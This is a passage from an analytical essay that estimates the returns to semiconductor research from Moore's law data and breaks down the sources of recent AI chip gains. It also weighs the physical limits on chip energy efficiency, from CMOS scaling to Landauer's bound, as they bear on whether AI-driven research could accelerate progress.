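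The value of r doesn't depend on the unit chosen for an idea, but comparing the two units helps narrow down β. With λ at 1, β must be above 0 because the percentage gain per researcher fell 18-fold, and below 1 because the absolute gain per researcher rose 64,000-fold, so r exceeds 1.

### Transistors, speed and price

There is good reason to suspect that the figure of 5 is too high. Bloom and colleagues wanted to show that research productivity had fallen, so they made cautious choices that would, if anything, understate the fall. For example, they assumed that Moore's law had never slowed, and noted that any slowing would strengthen their finding. But overstating output growth also raises r, so an assumption that was cautious for their purpose favors the conclusion that progress could accelerate.

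The physicist Richard Jones argues in Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again* that transistor count is the wrong measure of output, because users care about computing power. ("Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backward, a name that an analyst of the drug industry gave to falling research productivity.) Until the early 2000s, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so designers could run them faster without overheating the chip. When this stopped, transistor counts kept rising but speed did not keep up. According to data Jones cites from a standard textbook, the computing power of processors grew by 52 percent a year from 1984 to 2003, then by 23 percent a year, and by only 9 percent a year from 2011 to 2014.

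Jones then estimated how much the industry had to spend on research for each doubling of computing power, and found that the amount rose by about 18 percent a year. His figures can be turned into an r. If λ is 1, β equals the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology improves. Computing power grew by an average of about 39 percent a year from 1984 to 2014, so

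β ≈ ln(1.18) / ln(1.39) ≈ 0.5

and r is about 2. This is a rough figure, since Jones used unsmoothed yearly data and called his own method a bit crude. He also corrected spending for general inflation and not for the faster growth of researchers' pay, which makes r come out slightly too low.

Slower growth in research may explain some of the slowdown. Spending leveled off around 2000 and rose again only after 2010, and under the law of motion, progress slows when effort stops growing. But if β is 0.2, this can't explain all of it. Even if effort had stayed flat from 2003 to 2014, growth in computing power would have dropped from 52 to about 24 percent a year, and the actual rate was 9 percent. By this measure, returns diminished more steeply than the transistor count suggests.

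But processor speed understates how much chips have improved for AI. The textbook data measure how fast a general-purpose processor runs standard programs, many of which must run one step at a time. AI consists mostly of calculations that many circuits can do at once, so more transistors help even if none of them runs faster. The loop depends on price-performance, the calculations per second that a dollar buys. Epoch AI's researchers found that the price-performance of graphics processors, the type of chip that runs most AI, doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If research effort grew at its long-run rate of 6.8 percent a year in that period, r would be about 4.

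In the published article, Bloom and colleagues also measured output by the semiconductor industry's productivity growth from 1975 to 2011. By that measure, research productivity fell by a factor of 5 to 13, depending on which research they counted, according to a slide presentation of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bui (2025). Nobody in this dispute has found a measure of output by which chip research did not get harder. But r depends heavily on the measure chosen. It is 5 for transistors, about 4 for price-performance and about 2 for processor speed.

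### Whose research to count

The estimate of effort is just as uncertain. A January 2017 draft by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, also titled *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, put the rise in research effort at a factor of 78, over four times the later figure. The draft left out several large, old companies, including IBM and Toshiba, that already did a lot of semiconductor research in 1971. Adding conglomerates like these raised the estimate for 1971 and so lowered the measured growth since then. Intel's share of all chip research in 1971 fell from 2.7 percent in the draft to 0.4 percent in the later version.

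The following table shows what different choices do to r, keeping the assumption that transistor counts doubled every two years:

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | r |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm's research, scaled by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 7.2 |
| The same, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 11-fold | 6.2 |
| The main estimate | 18-fold | 5.2 |
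| All research of chip firms, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 26-fold | 4.6 |
| The main estimate in the January 2017 draft | 78-fold | 3.4 |
| Intel alone, scaled by patents | 347-fold | 2.5 |

The bottom two rows deserve little weight. Intel was only three years old in 1971, and it drew on what others had already learned and were still learning. Erdil and colleagues describe this as a general problem with new fields, where a narrow measure of research starts from a low base and can grow far faster than a broad one. The draft had a milder form of the same problem, which its authors were already working to correct.

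The case for the top row is stronger. In 1970, 75 percent of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8 percent were. Counting all of Intel's later research as work on Moore's law would therefore exaggerate the growth in effort. Patents are an imperfect guide to spending, though, because a company may patent heavily in software while its most expensive projects are new manufacturing processes.

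Guzey and colleagues start with that patent adjustment and add assumptions that eliminate the 8-fold rise. They first suppose that half of the later semiconductor patents concerned other devices, such as solar cells and sensors, which reduces the rise to 4-fold. They then suppose that the most talented people left for software, leaving the average chip researcher with only a quarter as many ideas. Under these assumptions, effective effort did not rise at all. If aging companies also became half as efficient, chip ideas would have become easier to find.

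They offer this as an exercise to show how fragile the 18-fold figure is, and think it extremely unlikely that the real requirement stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues answered that the objection holds only if as many equally good researchers worked on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. Wages should also reflect some of any decline in talent, though Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay follows ability closely enough. Even if these objections are right, they don't support doubts that progress could accelerate. If effort rose 4-fold, r would be about 11, and if it didn't rise at all, there would be no diminishing returns to overcome.

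### What the research budget leaves out

A more serious reason to doubt a high r is that the measured budget leaves out some causes of progress, such as manufacturing experience. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building an airplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles, a pattern now known as Wright's law. Similarly, as a chip factory gains experience with a process, a larger share of its chips work, and each working chip costs less.

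In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of production, against a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. For 62 technologies, they used each law to forecast costs from the data available at earlier dates, then compared the forecasts with actual costs. Wright's law was the most accurate, but Moore's law was close behind because production also tends to grow exponentially. When production doubles at regular intervals, the two laws make nearly the same predictions.

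Research spending also grew exponentially, so the same difficulty applies to r. If manufacturing experience accounted for half of the 21 doublings and research for the other half, r is about 2.6. Experience would have to account for about four fifths of the doublings to bring r down to 1. That seems implausible for transistor counts, because fitting more transistors on a chip usually requires a new process, which companies develop through research. It is more plausible for price-performance, which improves whenever a factory learns to make the same chip more cheaply. The distinction between research and experience matters because AI could do a lot of research quickly, but it would still have to manufacture chips to gain manufacturing experience.

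Computers in the laboratory have probably inflated r as well. An engineer in 2014 had far more computing power to design and simulate circuits than one in 1971. Dividing budgets by wages hides this, because a dollar spent on computers counts the same whether it buys a 1971 machine or a 2014 machine. The benefit then appears as higher productivity per researcher. If 1 percent more computing power in the laboratory is worth 0.1 percent more research effort, then effort grew by about 10.3 percent a year instead of 6.8, and r is 3.4. Some of the apparent return to human research would then come from better chips speeding up chip research, which is a weak form of the chip technology loop.

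Ideas from other fields have a similar effect. Bloom and colleagues give the example of an advance in materials science that leads to a better chip. They explain that such spillovers make research look more productive, and so don't undermine their result. Spillovers also make r look higher for the same reason, unless the research effort behind them grew more slowly than the chip industry's.

The opposite problem is that the budget includes things AI can't supply by thinking. Bloom and colleagues don't divide spending into salaries and equipment, so the share is unknown, but building test chips and trying out new manufacturing processes is expensive. Let s be the elasticity of research effort with respect to thinking, so that 1 percent more thinking with the same equipment adds s percent to effort. When better chips double the number of AI researchers, effort rises by a factor of only 2^s,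 and the condition for acceleration becomes

s · r > 1

With an r of 5, progress accelerates if s is above 0.2, but with an r of 2, s must be above 0.5. The higher r is, the more heavily research can depend on equipment while progress still accelerates.

### How much a ratio of two trends can show

Erdil and colleagues use the term "naive" method for dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of effort, and they consider it good enough for rough estimates. It gives the true r only if both quantities have grown at steady rates for a long time. Chip research doesn't quite meet that condition, because spending growth paused after 2000.

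Price effects are another source of error. When an industry already employs many of the best people, the researchers it adds may be less productive than the average one, so doubling its spending may not double real effort. Dividing spending by wages only partly corrects for this. If the correction is too small, real effort grew more slowly than measured effort, and the true r is higher than estimated.

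More fundamentally, a ratio cannot show that one trend caused the other. Erdil and colleagues propose that any measure of research effort should, at minimum, explain a technology's history better than the assumption that effort has no effect (λ = 0). They found that in many real cases, no available measure meets this standard. The Moore's law estimate can't meet it either, because Bloom and colleagues assumed a constant growth rate, which leaves no faster or slower periods for changes in effort to explain. The slowdown in computing power that followed the pause in spending growth suggests that effort matters, but it is only one episode, and the industry reached the limit on power use at about the same time.

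Chips surely would not have improved by themselves, so λ is above zero, but it is unclear how much of the improvement to credit to the measured research. Defensible estimates of r for 1971 to 2014 run from about 2, if output is measured by processor speed, to about 7, if it is measured by transistor counts and only research that patents tie to semiconductors is included. The lower half of that range is more relevant to AI, because price-performance has grown more slowly than transistor counts and because manufacturing experience and better laboratory computers deserve some of the credit. No single correction brings r down to 1 on reasonable assumptions, but two together could. If r is 2 by processor speed and half of the gain in speed came from manufacturing experience, then r for research alone is about 1.

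## Where have recent gains in chips come from, and are they shrinking?

The record from 1971 to 2014 is a guide to the future only if chips can keep improving in the ways they did then, or in new ways that work as well. For most of that period, the gains came from better manufacturing processes. AI chips have since improved very quickly, but much of that improvement came from changes in architecture, some of which can be made only once.

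### When smaller transistors were also faster

In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink transistors without making the chip hotter. The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to C · V² · f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it takes per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches per second. Suppose engineers reduce every dimension and the voltage by 30 percent. Capacitance then also falls by 30 percent, and the transistor can switch about 40 percent faster. Its power falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half of what it was. Each transistor also takes up about half the area, so the chip can hold twice as many without giving off more heat per square millimeter.

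Dennard scaling, as engineers call this, requires a lower voltage at every node. That became impractical in the early 2000s, because a transistor at very low voltage doesn't switch off completely and so leaks current. With the voltage fixed, each new node multiplies power per transistor by 0.7 × 1.4, or about 1, so twice as many transistors in the same area give off twice the heat. Cooling became too expensive around 2004 (Flamm 2018, *Measuring Moore's Law*), and Intel's clock speeds stalled at about 4 billion cycles per second. Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, which helps only with work that software can divide among them. In Flamm's tests of Intel's desktop processors, growth fell from about 60 percent a year in the late 1990s to between 17 and 25 percent after 2004, the same slowdown as in the textbook figures that Richard Jones cites.

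### The cost of a transistor

Transistors kept getting cheaper for longer. From the 1970s, a new node arrived about every three years and halved a transistor's area, while the cost of processing each unit of silicon area rose only slowly. Flamm calculates that these trends together lower the cost of a transistor by 21 percent a year. In the mid-1990s new nodes began to arrive every two years, which raises the annual decline to almost 30 percent. Flamm attributes the faster pace to a roadmap, first American and later international, that coordinated the many companies whose equipment and materials had to be ready at the same time. The speed-up is therefore weak evidence for the chip technology loop, although Flamm notes that cheaper computers also made chip engineering cheaper.

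Prices followed a similar pattern. The price of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, fell by 17 percent a year from 1990 to 1995 and by 46 percent a year from 1995 to 1999. Some of that speed-up was a return to normal, because the price had fallen almost as fast between 1974 and 1985, before a decade in which trade disputes disturbed it. The later slowdown is clearer. South Korean export prices for DRAM fell by 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose by 2 percent a year until 2016.

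By then the two-year cycle had ended too. Factories make chips on wafers, round slices of silicon, and larger wafers had repeatedly offset the rising cost of processing. Wafers last grew around 2002, and the increase Intel had expected for about 2012 never came. Intel told investors that its cost per transistor was still falling quickly in 2014, but companies that paid others to make their chips complained that their costs had stopped falling or had risen. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, skipped a node and waited five years for the next.

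Nvidia's main manufacturer is the Taiwanese company TSMC. The table shows the gains that TSMC states for its successive processes, with the step from 7 to 5 nanometers from WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm*. (The names no longer measure any part of the transistor. N2 is a 2-nanometer process, and A14 a 1.4-nanometer one.)

| Change of process | Extra speed at the same power | Or: power saved at the same speed | Density |
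|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm to 7 nm | 30 percent | 55 percent | 3 times |
| 7 nm to 5 nm | 15 percent | 30 percent | 1.84 times |
| 5 nm to N3E | 20 percent | over 30 percent | 1.6 times |
| N3E to N2P | 18 percent | 36 percent | 1.2 times |
| N2P to A16 | 8–10 percent | 15–20 percent | up to 1.1 times |
| N2 to A14 | up to 15 percent | up to 30 percent | over 1.2 times |

Under Dennard scaling, each new node made transistors 40 percent faster and halved their power at the same time. Designers now must choose between a smaller gain in speed and a smaller saving in power. The gains in speed and power have held up fairly well since the 5-nanometer node, but the gains in density have not. Density will have grown by about 6 percent a year between N2, which entered production in 2025, and A14, which is due in 2028. At the historical pace of a doubling every two years, it would have grown 2.8-fold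 over those three years. TSMC (2026) has announced A13, a node due in 2029 that will reduce the area of a chip by another 6 percent.

The table also suggests that heat is becoming less of a constraint than space. Between 16 and 7 nanometers, density tripled while power per transistor fell by 55 percent, so a square millimeter running at the same speed gave off about 35 percent more heat. Between N3E and N2P, density rises by 20 percent and power per transistor falls by 36 percent, so a square millimeter running at the same speed gives off about a quarter less heat.

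Memory on the chip has shrunk even less than logic, the circuits that calculate. This memory, called SRAM, keeps data close to the logic. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reports that an SRAM cell takes up 0.021 square micrometers in N3E, the same as in the 5-nanometer process. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher* blames the stall on random variation between transistors and on a conflict between reading and writing that is built into the usual six-transistor cell. On a chip that is 60 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 10 percent other circuits, shrinking only the logic by a factor of 1.6 reduces the chip's total area by less than a quarter.

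Reports disagree about how much the SRAM cell shrank at TSMC's next node, N2. Before TSMC presented its results, Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* put the cell at about 0.0175 square micrometers, a 17 percent reduction. gu-log's *TSMC Went Two Full Nodes — and SRAM Barely Moved?* (2026), a secondhand summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes almost no reduction at TSMC but says that Intel's newest process shrank Intel's cell by 23 percent.

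Density gains this small barely offset the rising price of a wafer. *Defying Moore* estimates that a wafer at 3 nanometers costs 2.6 times as much as one at 12 nanometers. The cost per transistor fell by 38 percent from 12 to 7 nanometers, by 16 percent from 7 to 5, and by only 4 percent from 5 to 3. SemiAnalysis estimates a larger improvement for the last step, about 15 percent, but still calls it the weakest for any major process in over 50 years.

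Factories have also become more expensive. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2018) put the cost of one at $7 billion in 2017. They put the cost of designing a new generation of chips and getting it into production at roughly the same amount, and both costs were still rising. Of 25 companies that made cutting-edge chips around 2000, three were still investing enough to keep making them.

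### A thousandfold gain in a decade

While improvements in chip manufacturing slowed, Nvidia's AI chips became about a thousand times faster. Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, broke this gain into its sources at a 2023 conference. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compares the K20X, a 2012 chip that could do about 4 trillion operations per second, with the H100, which can do 4,000 trillion. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the B200, which can do 20,000 trillion.

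| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 times | 32 times |
| Specialized instructions | 12.5 times | 12.5 times |
| Process | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| Sparsity | 2 times | 2 times |
| Chip size | – | 2 times |
| All together | 1,000 times | 4,800 times |

The K20X calculated with 32-bit numbers. Neural networks tolerate rounding, so later chips use 16, 8 or even 4 bits. A multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so numbers with a quarter of the digits need a sixteenth as many combinations. In Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 trillionths of a joule, while multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers takes 0.2 trillionths.

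Specialized instructions reduce the energy a chip spends on overhead for each calculation. Fetching and decoding an instruction and its inputs takes about 30 trillionths of a joule, 20 times the energy of a simple multiply-and-add. On newer chips, a single instruction multiplies whole blocks of numbers, doing about 100 times as much arithmetic for the same overhead. Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. If a developer sets two of every four numbers in a network to zero, the chip can finish in half the time.

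A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings. Dally attributes about four of them to number formats, 3.6 to instructions, one to sparsity and only 1.3 to the manufacturing process. Chip designers can't repeat most of this. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before a number reaches a single bit. Instruction overhead is now less than a fifth of the energy used for arithmetic, so eliminating it would save about 16 percent. Sparsity could go further, but only if networks still work with more of their numbers removed.

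The step from the H100 to the B200 brought a fivefold gain. A factor of 2 came from 4-bit numbers, another 2 from joining two of the largest chips that a factory can make, and about 1.2 from the manufacturing process. Instructions and sparsity, which had contributed to earlier gains, added nothing. The larger chip also uses more power. Over the full twelve years, Dally puts the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250 times, only a quarter of the gain in speed, which implies that power use rose about fourfold.

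Designers still have ideas for improving chips. Dally favors spacing numbers on a logarithmic scale. This reduces the largest rounding error of a 4-bit format from 33 to 9 percent, which could make very short formats more usable. In 2024 he expected about another tenfold gain in efficiency from sparsity, number formats and more efficient data movement. That is only about 3.3 doublings, compared with nearly nine from architecture between the K20X and the H100.

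### What a one-time jump is worth

One-time gains from specialization have always been available, but for decades they were rarely worth the money. Thompson and Spanuth attribute this to how fast general-purpose chips were improving. Suppose a specialized chip does its one task ten times as cheaply as a general-purpose chip. From 2000 to 2004, the performance of general-purpose chips per dollar grew by 48 percent a year, and at that rate they would close the gap in about six years. Since 2008 it has grown by less than 10 percent a year, so the specialized chip would keep its advantage for at least 24 years, which is long enough to pay back a very expensive design.

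Thompson and Spanuth worry that specialization will hurt users who still depend on general-purpose chips. Those chips improved because every buyer helped pay for the next generation. As the most valuable applications move to specialized chips, the market for general-purpose chips shrinks, their progress slows further, and more applications leave. Computing then splits into a fast lane of applications with specialized chips and a slow lane of those without them. AI is clearly in the fast lane, and its market is now large enough to fund new designs and processes by itself. But specialization as Thompson and Spanuth describe it gives a one-time jump in performance, and further growth has to come from somewhere else.

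Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), tried to measure how much growth specialization provides after the initial jump. They used the datasheets of 1,612 general-purpose processors and 1,001 graphics processors to model how fast a chip should be, given its number of transistors, their speed and the chip's power limit. They then divided each chip's actual gain by the gain its transistors should have produced, and called the result the chip specialization return.

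The gain from better design was small in established fields. Dedicated chips for mining Bitcoin became 510 times faster for their size in less than four years, but better transistors accounted for a factor of 307 and better design for only 1.7. Chips for decoding video became up to 64 times faster, but the best of them used their transistors no better than the first. In computer graphics, speed rose 13- to 16-fold, of which better design contributed a factor of at most 1.6. The gain from design was larger in chips for neural networks, up to sixfold in a few years, but Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected it to level off as the field matured.

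They then projected how far each field could go once transistors stopped improving, which they assumed would happen at 5 nanometers. They drew one line on which performance rises in proportion to what the transistors can do, and a flatter, logarithmic one:

| Field | Further gain in speed | Further gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Video decoding | 3–130 times | 1.2–14 times |
| Graphics | 1.4–2.5 times | 1.4–1.7 times |
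| Neural networks (on reprogrammable chips) | 2.1–3.4 times | 2.7–3.5 times |
| Bitcoin mining | 2–20 times | 1.4–5 times |

The assumption about the last node was wrong, since 3- and 2-nanometer processes are already in production. The projection for neural networks also looks far too low as a guide to AI chips in general. Peak speed rose 77-fold from the Quadro RTX 8000, a 12-nanometer Nvidia chip from 2018, to the B200, which still belongs to the 5-nanometer family. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied reprogrammable chips running particular networks and warned that a young field is hard to predict.

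Their division between transistors and design holds up better. The scaling estimates in *Defying Moore* imply 4.5 times as many transistors per square millimeter at 5 nanometers as at 12, or about 9 times as many in total with two chips in place of one. If designers had also used all of the transistors' additional speed, the factor would be 18. Of the factor of 77, this rough calculation leaves a factor of 4 to 8 for specialization, so transistors supplied at least half of the doublings.

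Dally credits process with far less, a factor of 2.5. But TSMC's figures imply that density rose 5.5-fold between 16 and 5 nanometers alone, so his factor can't include all the additional transistors. He seems to count much of their contribution under the designs that used them. Because specialized circuits need transistors, the slowdown in density threatens architectural gains as well. Yu and Wentzlaff (2026), in *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, model the next eight nodes after 3 nanometers and find that if current approaches continue, matching the performance gains of the past would require at least 78 times the chip area and 117 times the manufacturing cost.

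Better architecture could postpone this. *Defying Moore* describes an AI chip design that outperforms the H100 in simulation, although it uses an older 12-nanometer process. The design leaves out features that AI doesn't need, such as 64-bit arithmetic, and moves data more efficiently. If a physical chip confirmed the simulated performance, it would mean that even the H100 made rather poor use of its transistors.

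### Speed, bandwidth, dollars and watts

Whether gains are shrinking also depends on what one measures. The table below compares three generations of Nvidia chips: the A100 (2020), H100 (2022) and B200 (2024). The first three rows come from Dally's slides, including some from an earlier talk for the ACM, a computing society. The last row comes from Epoch AI, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits each operation uses, so that halving the bits and doubling the speed doesn't count as progress.

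| Measure | A100 to H100 | H100 to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, including new number formats | 3.2 times | 5 times |
| Peak speed on 8-bit numbers | 3.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| Speed per dollar, adjusted for number format | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |

The first row shows progress speeding up, while the second shows it slowing down. The B200 consists of two chips, so its gain on 8-bit numbers is only 1.25-fold per chip. The rows for bandwidth and dollars also show progress speeding up, but from a weaker previous generation.

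Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read data from the separate memory beside it. A language model has to read its parameters again and again as it writes, so faster arithmetic doesn't help if the data arrive too slowly. *Defying Moore* shows how strongly this limits the benefit of a better manufacturing process. Suppose a chip spends 64 percent of its time on arithmetic, 26 percent waiting for memory and 10 percent on other delays. Moving from a 12-nanometer process to a 3-nanometer one makes the arithmetic 14.5 times faster and shortens the other delays, but the wait for memory stays the same. The whole task then runs at most 2.9 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast arithmetic, it would run less than four times as fast. Better memory chips and better ways of connecting them have increased bandwidth, and TSMC plans packages for 2028 that hold about ten large processors and 20 stacks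 of memory, but these advances cost extra.

Price-performance is the most important measure for the chip technology loop, and its growth has not slowed so far. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent. *Trends in AI*, also from Epoch AI, still gave 49 percent as the current figure in November 2026. One growth model from 2026 assumes that hardware improves by 37 percent a year, an Epoch AI figure near the bottom of the plausible range.

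Three years is a short period, and progress during it was very uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200. But the rate since 2016 is also 49 percent a year, since the GB300, an improved Blackwell chip, delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100 did then. The GB300 delivers 2.3 times as much per dollar as the H100 at the H100's reduced 2025 price. These data end in 2025, so they don't include Rubin, Nvidia's next generation.

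Prices reflect competition as well as technology. The H100's performance per dollar rose by about a quarter between early 2023 and late 2025 without any change to the chip, because its price fell and other prices rose. Google's TPU v6e, a chip designed for AI, appears to offer almost six times the H100's performance per dollar in Epoch AI's data, but Google makes it for its own use, and its cost in the data is only what Google pays its suppliers. If Nvidia had to accept lower profit margins, performance per dollar could jump without any new research, though again only once.

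Speed per watt has grown a little more slowly, with a long-run trend of 40 percent a year (Rahman 2024, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*). Peak speed on 16-bit numbers has grown 36 percent a year (Rahman, *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*). The H100 is 3.2 times as fast as the A100 on 8-bit numbers but draws 700 watts instead of 400, so it does only 1.8 times as much per watt. Speed per watt matters more as electricity becomes scarce. If a data center's power supply is fixed and chips are easy to get, the number of AI researchers it can run grows with speed per watt. Growth of 40 percent a year instead of 49 lowers r by about a sixth for the same research effort.

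## How far can chips still improve before physical limits?

Physics limits how many operations a chip can do per joule of energy, and so how many AI researchers a fixed power supply can run. Today's transistor technology can probably become about 50 times more efficient. The most general limit, set by the minimum energy needed to erase information, is millions of times above the efficiency of current chips.

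### What today's transistors allow

Almost all chips use CMOS, a technology that represents each 0 or 1 by electric charge. Each time a transistor switches, most of the energy in that charge turns into heat. The wires between transistors hold charge as well, so changing the signal on a wire also costs energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, added up the two costs for the most efficient chip they thought possible:

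energy per operation = N · Q + N · C · L · V²

N is the number of transistors that switch in one operation, and each switch charges one wire. The table lists the other quantities. Ho and colleagues considered operations on 4-bit numbers, the lowest-energy operations that AI can use.

| Quantity | Range for the best possible chip | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|
| N, switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A bare multiplier has about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time, but a chip also needs control circuits |
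| Q, heat per switch | 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules | With less energy, random heat would cause errors |
| C, capacitance of the wire | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimeter | It has stayed at about 2 since 2007 |
| L, average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometers | It shrinks with the transistors, and is now about 240 |
| V, voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | It is now about 0.7 |

Lowering the voltage offers the largest energy saving on wires because the energy they use is proportional to the square of the voltage. Going from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would cut it 49-fold. In theory transistors can switch at 0.036 volts, but at that voltage a transistor that is on would carry only about four times as much current as one that is off. Correcting the resulting errors would probably use more energy than the low voltage saves.

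With every quantity in the middle of its range, switching and wires each use about 5 × 10^−17 joules per operation. Ho and colleagues then drew random values from the ranges many times and got a typical result of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule. This is about half of what the middle values give, because an unfavorable draw for either switching or wires is enough to raise the total energy.

The H100 does about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. If a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, the estimated ceiling is 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation on this estimate is a factor of 5 in either direction, so the ceiling could easily be 40 or 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

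The H100 is also a 2022 chip. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that efficiency is still improving by roughly 40 percent a year, which compounds to about a factor of 4 since then. That leaves a possible further gain of about 50-fold, or 10- to 260-fold within one standard deviation.

Some of this gain could come from architecture. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it does per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip's transistors are used for these operations, that is still about ten times the minimum. Removing the excess transistors would save energy, but the chip could then do fewer kinds of work.

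The limit on energy efficiency also limits price-performance. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and running it for five years takes about $3,000 of electricity. If chips became free but no more energy-efficient, a dollar would buy only 11 times as much compute, unless electricity became cheaper.

### Moving data

The actual limit may be lower, because Ho and colleagues mainly counted the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits. Chips also have to fetch data from memory and from one another. Sending one bit off the chip takes 1 to 10 trillionths of a joule, at least six times the energy of a whole 16-bit operation.

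Moving data takes time as well as energy. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modeled how this restricts large training runs. An H100 can do about 300 multiply-and-add steps in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, so it has to use each number it reads many times to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, allows this reuse. For square matrices, the arithmetic grows with the cube of the side length and the data only with its square. The H100 can keep its circuits busy if the side length is at least about 900.

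Splitting a training run among more chips gives each chip a smaller block of work. Halving every side of a block cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so the chip needs twice as much data per calculation. As the blocks shrink, the chips eventually spend much of their time waiting for data.

Developers can enlarge the blocks by using a larger batch, which is the text the model processes between updates of its parameters. Each batch yields an estimate of how the parameters should change, and once that estimate is precise, adding more text to the batch helps little. The updates must happen one after another, and the calculations in successive layers of the model must too.

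This sets an absolute limit on the size of a training run of fixed length. Suppose a model has 100 blocks of layers, and each block requires four matrix multiplications in sequence per update. Each multiplication takes at least 9 millionths of a second, including communication, so an update takes at least 3.6 thousandths of a second. A three-month run can therefore make at most about 2.2 billion updates. With batches of 4 million tokens, it can process 8.8 × 10^15 tokens, enough for a model with 4.4 × 10^14 parameters at Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the largest possible run is about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

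Efficiency drops much earlier. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, H100s begin to lose a substantial share of their speed in runs above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Cutting all delays tenfold raises this threshold to 10^29, connecting every chip with the fastest links raises it to 4 × 10^29, and doing both raises it to 5 × 10^31. If useful batch sizes grow as fast with compute as the Chinese lab DeepSeek has reported, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^33 even with unchanged hardware, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic. Cost may be the first limit, since a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

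These limits apply to training a single model, so they restrict the use of new compute to train a larger and better one. They don't prevent better chips from running more AI researchers, because copies of a finished model can work separately.

### Landauer's bound

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release at least kT · ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterward it has a known value. Thermodynamics does not allow that uncertainty to disappear, so it must pass into the surroundings as heat. At room temperature the bound is

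1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, converts the minimum energy needed to erase a bit into a limit on operations per joule. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases at least 8 bits. The note rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips do about 10^13, so the limit is about 3 million times higher.

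*Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts language models at 10^19 to 10^20 times the bound, and a single logic gate at about 1,000 to 1 million times the bound per switch. Most of the gap for language models comes from the roughly one trillion operations a model needs for each token, which better algorithms could reduce but better chips could not.

Ordinary transistors can't reach the bound, because heat would randomly flip their bits. In the simplest model, a bit behind an energy barrier of n · kT · ln 2 flips with a probability of 2^(−n) per attempt. At n = 1, it would flip half the time. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second, so it has about 2^67 chances for an error each second. Limiting errors to one per second would therefore require an n of about 67. This agrees with Ho and colleagues' allowance for reliability, which is one to two orders of magnitude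 above the bound.

Brains show that computing can be much more energy-efficient than it is today. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the human brain does roughly 30 to 3,000 times as much computation per joule as current AI hardware, although it is hard to say what counts as an operation in a brain.

Single laboratory devices have come much closer to the bound. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, moved a magnetic vortex back and forth between two resting places in a superconducting film, which could stand for 0 and 1. Their numerical analysis indicates that erasing such a bit would take less than ten times the bound. The film has to be kept at 4.2 kelvins, where the bound is about 70 times lower than at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator would use about 70 joules to remove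 each joule of heat from something that cold, so cooling by itself saves no energy.

### Stacking, light and reversible chips

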